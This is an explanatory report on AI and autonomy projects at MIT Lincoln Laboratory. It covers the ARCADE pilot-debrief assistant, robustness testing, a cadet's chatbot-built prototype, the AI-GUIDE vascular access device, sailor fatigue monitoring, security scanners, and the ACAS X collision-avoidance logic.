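The Laboratory advertised two jobs in its Tactical Autonomy Group in July 2026. Neither notice names a division, but the *Tactical Autonomy* web page is in the Tactical Systems part of the Laboratory's site, which places the group in the ISR and Tactical Systems Division. The group is not on the Laboratory's May 2025 chart, so it is either new or renamed.

The group builds the software and hardware that let robots and drones perceive their surroundings, make decisions, learn and move. It field-tests systems and hands them over to the military and the intelligence agencies. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Autonomy Engineer-Associate Staff* (2026) advertises a job developing systems from concept to operational prototype. The Laboratory's *Autonomous Systems Lab Manager* (2026) advertises a job running the Autonomous Systems Development Facility, where engineers from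 across the Laboratory test prototypes. The manager will maintain a varied fleet of robots, fly drones indoors and outdoors, and give demonstrations for sponsors.

One of the group's projects gives robots hyperspectral cameras, which record many narrow bands of light, to help them assess the terrain ahead. Another pairs ground vehicles with aircraft for off-road missions. The group also works on small drones that maneuver together in large numbers and on an exoskeleton that adapts to its wearer.

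The group leads work on ARCADE, an AI assistant for fighter pilots described in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Human-AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE*. The Air Force plans to fly large, jet-powered uncrewed aircraft alongside crewed fighters. After a mission, pilots go over what happened and why, but an uncrewed aircraft has no human pilot to question. ARCADE takes in the mission plan and the flight data so that pilots can ask it questions as if they were talking to the aircraft's autonomous pilot. A debrief may involve dozens of questions, which pilots would otherwise have to answer from the raw data themselves.

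ARCADE grew out of an internally funded project led by Hosea Siu and Rohan Paleja. They had learned how important debriefs are from an Air Force unit that flies the MQ-9 Reaper drone. In early July, probably in 2026, the team delivered a prototype to the Air Force unit in Nevada that experiments with the new aircraft. The Laboratory hopes the whole Air Force will eventually use it.

Andrew Heier, who leads the program, says that ARCADE has the same problems as public language models, including invented answers and bias, and that commercial models do not understand pilots' jargon. The team says it has made progress on these problems but gives no error rates. ARCADE has particular difficulty reliably explaining why an aircraft did something. Flight data can show when an aircraft turned left, but unless the autopilot also recorded the calculation behind the turn, ARCADE has to infer the reason.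 A plausible but wrong answer could lead pilots to expect behavior that the aircraft will not repeat.

In a separate project, the laboratory and an MIT campus robotics group are trying to pair divers with underwater robots for work such as inspecting infrastructure and clearing mines. The robot collects and processes sensor data, and the diver interprets anything ambiguous. Teamwork between people and robots is less advanced underwater because communication and navigation are much harder there.

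### Testing AI on unfamiliar inputs

The Laboratory set out its approach to testing in its advice to NIST on managing AI risk, which came before NIST published a framework on the subject in 2023. Kratkiewicz and colleagues, whose contributors included Sanjeev Mohindra, complained that tests in academic papers were often improvised and hard to compare. They suggested borrowing several methods from software testing and safety engineering:

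- Metamorphic testing checks a relationship between inputs and outputs when the right answer is unknown. A tiny change to an image, for instance, should not cause a large change in the result.
- Targeted stress testing applies the disturbances that a system is likely to meet in its intended use.
- Broad stress testing applies common problems such as noise and missing data.
- Adaptive stress testing searches for any conditions that make the system fail.

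They also wanted developers to ask, before designing anything, whether AI was suitable for the job and what consequences its errors would have. Users could trust a system too little as well as too much, and people might need to audit every high-stakes decision. Developers would also have to make trade-offs, since making a model more robust could make it less fair or less private.

The Embedded and AI Systems Group now works on these problems in a project called ASERT. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *AI Systems Engineering and Reliability Technologies* explains that neural networks can break down when their inputs are noisy or differ from their training data, even without an attack. The project combines classifiers, detectors and people so that one can make up for another's weaknesses. It also tries to make confidence scores more reliable, because people use them to decide when to trust a system.

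ASERT's staff are working with an AI Accelerator project on an open-source toolbox, evidently the Responsible AI Toolbox that the group lists among its projects. The toolbox lets researchers configure an experiment and repeat it at scale. For example, they can run the same test on two models, or on one model with increasing amounts of noise, and know that nothing else has changed.

One use of the toolbox is to analyze models that assess building damage from overhead images. The Laboratory gives no results, but a hypothetical example shows what such an analysis could reveal. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to every answer. On clear images like those it trained on, it assesses 900 of 1,000 buildings correctly, so its confidence scores are accurate. On hazy images from a different disaster, it assesses only 700 of 1,000 correctly but still assigns 90% confidence. A relief team that accepted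 all the answers for the hazy images would expect 100 errors but get 300. Better uncertainty estimates would lower the scores on those images, and the team could have a person check those buildings.

### The AI Accelerator

The Laboratory's partners in the AI Accelerator are the MIT campus and the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force. Mohindra leads the Laboratory's part, and Colonel Scott Ruppel directed the program for the Air Force in 2025.

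Two projects won the program's awards in 2025. A project on rescue missions received the Directors' Award for its collaboration with Air Force Special Operations Command. The project is developing algorithms for a fleet of autonomous vehicles that would find people in conflict and disaster zones and send information to their rescuers. The Transition Award went to the network security project whose tools Nvidia and US Cyber Command have adopted. The Laboratory also credits that team's policy analyses with influencing government policy, Air Force doctrine and copyright practices around the world, but gives no examples.

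The Accelerator also runs the Phantom Program, in which service members work on their own AI projects. One participant is using a decade of Air Force contract data to predict what new contracts will cost. Another, a Marine, is building a system of AI agents to help military lawyers with legal research (DAF-MIT AI Accelerator, *Phantoms translating real-world operational constraints into innovative solutions*). In an article on the Accelerator's website, *DAF-MIT AI Accelerator Phantom projects show human expertise remains central to military*, Leonard (2026) concluded from the program's March 2026 briefings that an expert who knows how to use a model often matters more than the model.

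The Phantom project with the fullest public account tested what someone without technical expertise could do. Joshua Lynch, an Air Force cadet who had never written code, spent three months trying to build a military application by instructing chatbots. Laura Niss, of the Embedded and AI Systems Group, mentored Lynch and tracked how the cadet's opinion of AI changed.

Lynch began with an ambitious plan for an application that would recognize targets, manage battlefield communications and carry out autonomous strikes, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airman explores whether novice coders can develop AI programs for military applications*. The application was meant to reduce collateral damage and help the team survive. Lynch used paid versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, mostly through their ordinary chat pages, and built the final version with a Google tool for making applications.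 The chatbots often changed code unrelated to the request. Lynch learned to break problems into small pieces and steer conversations back to the subject. Working around the chatbots' limits took up most of the three months.

The finished prototype could analyze tactical maps and draft mission-planning documents, which was much less than Lynch had planned. It also had a serious security flaw. Lynch thought it was processing documents locally, but it was sending them over the internet to Google's Gemini model. With real mission plans, that could have exposed sensitive information.

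The Laboratory's article says the project showed that chatbots can help nontechnical service members produce "viable software applications", while *From Hype to Reality* (Lynch and Niss, 2026) emphasizes the gap between AI companies' demonstrations and what worked in practice. The paper's account fits the evidence better, since the prototype dropped the battlefield functions and was not secure enough for its intended use. Both accounts describe one person's experience with chatbots that newer models have replaced, so they are a poor guide to how well AI writes code now.

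The security flaw is a more lasting lesson, because better code would not necessarily have prevented it. Sending documents to an outside model is a normal way to build such an application, and Lynch did not know to ask where the documents went. The prototype impressed Niss, who sees such tools as a way for service members to show technical experts what they need. The experts would still have to review the code before anyone used it with sensitive documents.

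## AI in medicine, biological defense, public safety and aviation

The Biotechnology and Human Systems Division works on disaster response, defense against biological and chemical weapons, and the health of service members and civilians. The Homeland Protection and Air Traffic Control Division works on security in public places and on aviation safety. In both divisions, AI is usually one component of a larger device or system.

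### The biotechnology division's five groups

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's May 2025 chart lists five numbered groups in the biotechnology division, which use AI to different degrees:

- The Human Resilience Technology Group (Group 21) builds sensors and software for wildfires, storms, rescues and evacuations. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Human Resilience Technology* features a machine learning tool for assessing floods, ML-HYDRAS, and an emergency chatbot, CrisisChat. Both seem to be still in development.
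- The Counter-WMD Systems Group (Group 22) works on defenses against weapons of mass destruction. Its leader, Benjamin Ervin, has experience in sensing algorithms and machine learning, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory.
- The Biological and Chemical Technologies Group (Group 23) includes computational biologists who study how viruses evolve to infect people.
- The Human Health and Performance Systems Group (Group 24) develops medical technology, including AI-GUIDE, the division's best-documented AI project.
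- The Bioanalytics Systems and Technologies Group (Group 25) probably analyzes biological samples, judging by its name. It is unclear how much it uses AI.

### AI-GUIDE

AI-GUIDE is a handheld device meant to let a medic in the field place a catheter, a thin tube, in a large, deep vein. A badly bleeding patient may need one to receive blood and drugs, but placing it normally takes an experienced physician in a hospital. In a future large war, a wounded soldier might wait a day or more for that care. Laura Brattain and Brian Telfer led the device's development with physicians at Massachusetts General Hospital, according to MIT News' *Handheld surgical robot can help stem fatal blood loss*.

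The hardest part is getting a needle into the vein. After that, the operator passes a guide wire through the needle, removes the needle and slides the catheter over the wire. Brattain, Pierce and colleagues (2021), in *AI-Enabled, Ultrasound-Guided Handheld Robotic Device for Femoral Vascular Access*, describe how the device helps with the femoral vein, in the groin:

1. The user attaches the device to a commercial ultrasound probe, places it near the crease of the groin and moves it inward. The probe produces 30 cross-sectional images a second.
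2. A neural network finds the femoral artery, the femoral vein and any point where a vessel branches. If it finds a branch, the display directs the user to move the device toward the patient's head, because puncturing a vessel below the branch is riskier.
3. The software outlines the vein, calculates its center and depth, and checks that the artery is not in the needle's path. In 65% of people the artery partly overlaps the vein.
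4. The user follows a dot and crosshairs instead of interpreting the ultrasound image. The dot turns green when the path is clear and the device is lined up with the vein's center to within 10% of the vein's diameter, or 1 millimeter for a vein 1 centimeter wide.
5. The user presses a button, and a motor drives the needle in at the calculated angle. A vein's wall can bend inward instead of breaking, so the needle goes slightly past the center. If no blood appears, the motor moves the needle back and forth to try again.
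6. When blood enters a clear syringe, it blocks a beam of light. The device detects this and stops the needle.
7. The user pushes a preloaded guide wire through the needle into the vein. The needle then retracts, leaving the wire in place for the catheter.

The researchers retrained a general object-detection network on 19,000 labeled ultrasound images of pigs. They saved labor by having the network label new images and experts correct its mistakes. In single test images, the network found 96% of arteries but only 89% of veins, whose shapes vary more. When the network misses a vessel, the software uses the vessel's position in earlier images.

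Brattain and colleagues tested the device on an artificial groin and on three anesthetized pigs:

| Test | Operators | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting the needle in the artificial groin | 11, from an administrator to a senior radiologist | 33 | All reached the vessel in under a minute |
| Finding the insertion point in a live pig | 5, with 0 to 15 years of medical training | 20 | Average of 53 seconds |
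| Inserting the needle in pigs with normal blood pressure | 1 radiologist | 39 | 92% succeeded |
| Inserting the needle in pigs with low blood pressure | The same radiologist | 55 | 78% succeeded |
| Placing a complete catheter in a pig | The same radiologist | 6 | Average of 80 seconds |

Low blood pressure, which a bleeding soldier is likely to have, makes the vein smaller and easier to push out of shape. A second attempt helped, and in the final experiment the radiologist succeeded within two tries in all 22 trials at normal pressure and 21 of 22 at low pressure.

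These results are close to what experienced clinicians achieve on hospital patients, but they do not show that a medic could do as well. Novices never inserted a needle into a live animal. The radiologist could not see the ultrasound image, but had seven years of experience and may have held the device more steadily than a novice would. Brattain and colleagues consider operator movement a real risk. The pigs' veins were also only 1.5 to 2 centimeters deep, while human veins can be up to 4 centimeters deep.

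Later publicity gives higher success rates than the 2021 figures, which work out to about 84% for all 94 attempts. *AI-GUIDE*, an undated poster on the device's commercial development, gives 95% for pigs, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory's leaflet *Artificial Intelligence Guided Ultrasound Intervention Device* gives 99% for animals. The higher rates may come from later tests or from counting second attempts, but neither document gives the number of trials.

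### From prototype to product

Staff from the Laboratory and the hospital founded AutonomUS Medical Technologies to bring AI-GUIDE to market. The Army's Combat Casualty Care Research Program had paid for the original development, and the project went from idea to working prototype and startup within three years. The company has since raised money from private investors, the Department of War and the National Institutes of Health.

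The project won a 2026 award for technology transfer while the transfer was still under way, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Life-saving Lincoln Laboratory technology wins 2026 Excellence in Technology Transfer Award*. Much of the work on blood vessels had already gone to AutonomUS, which has a Breakthrough Device designation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The designation speeds up the agency's review but does not permit sales.

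The Laboratory also says that "clinical testing" at the hospital proved the device viable. The phrase may refer to imaging, since the leaflet mentions tracking vessels in human data but reports needle insertion only in animals. *Current State and Future of Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Interventional Radiology*, a review by outside researchers, describes AI-GUIDE's results as preclinical and notes that a competing handheld robot, Mendaera's Focalist, already has FDA clearance.

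The Laboratory and the Army are adapting AI-GUIDE for nerve blocks, injections that numb part of the body while the patient stays alert. To guide these injections, the software has to find the sheath of tissue around the femoral nerve, which varies more in shape than a blood vessel. In *Deep Learning-Based Tracking of Neurovascular Features*, Gjesteby, Carruthers and colleagues (2026) trained the system on 55,455 images from 20 pigs. In eight live pigs, two operators lined up the device with a target in 59 of 60 trials, taking 40.5 seconds on average.

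The 60 trials exclude four in which the software froze. Counting those as failures would lower the success rate from 98% to 92%. Success also meant reaching the target the software had chosen, and the operators did not insert a needle to check that the target was right. Brian Kirkwood, the Army officer who leads the project, had made the stronger claim in *USAISR, MIT Team Up on AI Tool for Nerve Block Anesthetics* (Lagasse, 2025) that a person with minimal experience could place a needle in under 40 seconds. The published tests support the speed of finding a target, but not yet the accuracy of the injection.

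### Sailors' sleep

The Command Readiness, Endurance and Watchstanding (CREW) system collects sleep data from sailors' wearable devices. Investigators cited fatigue as a factor in two 2017 Navy ship collisions, according to Military Times' *Starlink, Oura rings to help monitor sailor fatigue underway* (2025). In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Navy collect fatigue data systematically. Two years later, the office found that the Navy had not fully carried out its plan to collect the data with wearables.

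Sailors wear commercial smart rings, which automatically upload their data to hubs around the ship. The system works without an internet connection. The Naval Health Research Center runs the program, and the Laboratory built the software that processes the data and sends it to a tool for scheduling watch shifts, according to U.S. Pacific Fleet. DVIDS, the military's news service, reported that the Navy planned a 2024 trial at sea with about 200 sailors.

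MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that, in demonstrations, CREW got useful information to commanders in two minutes instead of two weeks. The gain seems to come from collecting and moving the data automatically. The faster delivery is not evidence that sailors slept more or made fewer mistakes.

The current system does not appear to use AI for its own analysis. Lamkin (2026), in *NHRC Showcases CREW Fatigue Risk Monitoring System at Pentagon Lab Day*, mentions AI only as a possible addition to future versions. One candidate is Navy-funded sleep-classification software from Arcascope that uses AI. Arcascope's *Continuous, best-in-class open source sleep classification with extreme runtimes* (2025) names CREW as the program the software is meant for. The commercial rings may also use machine learning to estimate sleep from movement and pulse.

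### Illness and biological threats

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's other health monitors include sensors that detect heat injury and software that helps diagnose brain trauma. The Laboratory reports that its health-monitoring systems have reached thousands of military personnel, but does not specify which use AI. Because these examples concern injuries, they are not evidence of a working system that warns of infection before symptoms appear.

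MIT Lincoln Laboratory had begun using AI to speed up drug discovery during the COVID-19 pandemic, shortly before its biotechnology division opened, according to a letter from then-director Eric Evans. It was also automating contact tracing, which finds people who have been near an infected person. The Human Resilience Technology Group's page features a later Laboratory report on automated exposure notification, a related method that warns people through their phones and does not need AI.

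In biological defense, the clearest current use of AI is analyzing genetic material. In August 2026 the Counter-WMD Systems Group advertised for a biologist to analyze sequencing data with methods that include machine learning (MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Tech Staff* (2026)). Some of the data is metagenomic, which means it comes from all the organisms in a sample. An analyst looking for a dangerous microbe has to pick out its genetic fragments from those of many harmless ones. The advertisement is evidence that the group does research in this area, but it doesn't show that a detector for such microbes is in use.

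Some of the division's other work on biological and chemical threats relies on conventional methods. Jaimes and Tomezsko describe 1,139 computer simulations that paired 17 coronaviruses with 67 human proteins to study how the viruses had evolved to infect people. They do not describe the simulations as AI. TOSSIT, a baseball-sized sensor that soldiers can throw into a dangerous area, draws air across a card of dyes and watches for color changes with a camera. The Laboratory does not describe TOSSIT as using AI either. It says the sensor detects chemical and biological threats, but its examples, such as nerve agents and fentanyl dust, are all chemical.

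### The homeland division and its missing AI group

The homeland division has six groups, none with AI in its name. They cover decision support, transportation safety, air traffic control and weather, sensors and analytics, protection systems, and energy. The division still had an AI Software Architectures and Algorithms Group in March 2021, when USGIF, the geospatial intelligence foundation, last updated its biography of the group's leader, but the group is not on the May 2025 chart.

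It is not publicly known whether the Laboratory renamed the group, merged it with others or dissolved it. Hired's *Machine Learning/Artificial Intelligence Researcher*, an undated job notice, lists counterterrorism, human trafficking, disaster response and homeland protection among the group's subjects. Those subjects now overlap with the work of several groups, including the biotechnology division's Human Resilience Technology Group. The Laboratory may have divided the staff among them, but the overlap is weak evidence of this.

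### Video review and weapon scanning

The homeland division and the Department of Homeland Security developed two security systems for crowded places where checkpoints are impractical, such as arenas and transit stations. The first, Vantage Point, uses AI to search recordings from large networks of surveillance cameras, so guards do not have to watch them all. The Laboratory and the company Doradus Labs have installed the software at several public facilities. Developers are now making it easier for operators to set up their own searches and live alerts.

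The second system scans people for hidden guns and explosives as they walk past. It makes ten images a second using millimeter waves, which are radio waves that pass through clothing but reflect off skin and metal. A company called Liberty Defense has installed it in arenas, malls and airports. The Laboratory mentions AI only for the next version, a prototype that combines sharper scans with metal detection and uses AI to pinpoint threats.

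The Laboratory has not published error rates for either system. Whether the scanner is practical may depend on its false alarm rate. If 20,000 people enter an arena and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of them, guards have to stop 200 unarmed people.

### ACAS X and the cost of an alert

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn pilots, or direct uncrewed aircraft, when another aircraft comes too close. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Department of War fund it. The Laboratory has made versions for airliners and for large and small uncrewed aircraft, and planned to finish one for helicopters, ACAS Xr, in 2026.

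A collision-avoidance system has to balance two kinds of error. If it alerts too late, the aircraft may collide. If it alerts too often, pilots make needless maneuvers and may start to ignore it. ACAS X uses dynamic programming, a method for making a series of decisions under uncertainty. Designers assign a large cost to a collision and a small cost to an alert. The method then finds the action with the lowest expected cost:

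expected cost of an action = its immediate cost + average cost of the situations it may lead to

The average gives more weight to more likely situations and assumes the system will make the best choice in each. Because the cost of acting now depends on what could happen later, the calculation starts at the end and works backward.

Suppose a collision costs 1,000 points and an alert costs 1. At the last moment when an alert could help, the aircraft may be in one of two situations:

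- In the dangerous one, the chance of a collision is 2% without an alert and 0.1% with one. Staying silent has an expected cost of 20, and alerting costs 1 + 1 = 2, so the system should alert.
- In the safer one, the chance is 0.05% without an alert and 0.01% with one. Staying silent costs 0.5 and alerting costs 1.1, so the system should stay silent.

A few seconds earlier, an alert would leave a 0.01% chance of a collision, for an expected cost of 1.1. If there is a 10% chance that the dangerous situation will develop, waiting has an expected cost of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65, so the system should wait. If the chance is 50%, the expected cost of waiting is 1.25, so it should alert immediately.

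A real system has to account for many more positions, speeds and maneuvers. Engineers can do the calculation in advance and store the results in a lookup table on the aircraft. A collision-avoidance system can treat the other aircraft's movements as uncertain, whereas EDGES, the Laboratory's dogfighting program, has to plan against an opponent who is trying to win. The Laboratory reports that ACAS X also uses machine learning, but does not explain what for.

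Helicopters need their own version of the collision avoidance system because they often fly low and near other aircraft, where an ordinary system could produce many needless alerts. The helicopter version, ACAS Xr, accounts for nearby terrain and can recommend turns. The Laboratory's researchers predict that it will cut the risk of a midair collision by more than 95% and that its alerts will fit normal helicopter flying.

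The Laboratory gives neither the starting risk nor the expected number of alerts, so the prediction covers only one side of the trade-off. NASA and the helicopter maker Sikorsky have evaluated ACAS Xr in flight. Such tests can show whether the alerts work as intended, but collisions are too rare for a few flights to confirm the 95% figure. Its accuracy depends on how closely the Laboratory's analysis matches real helicopter encounters and on whether pilots follow the alerts.
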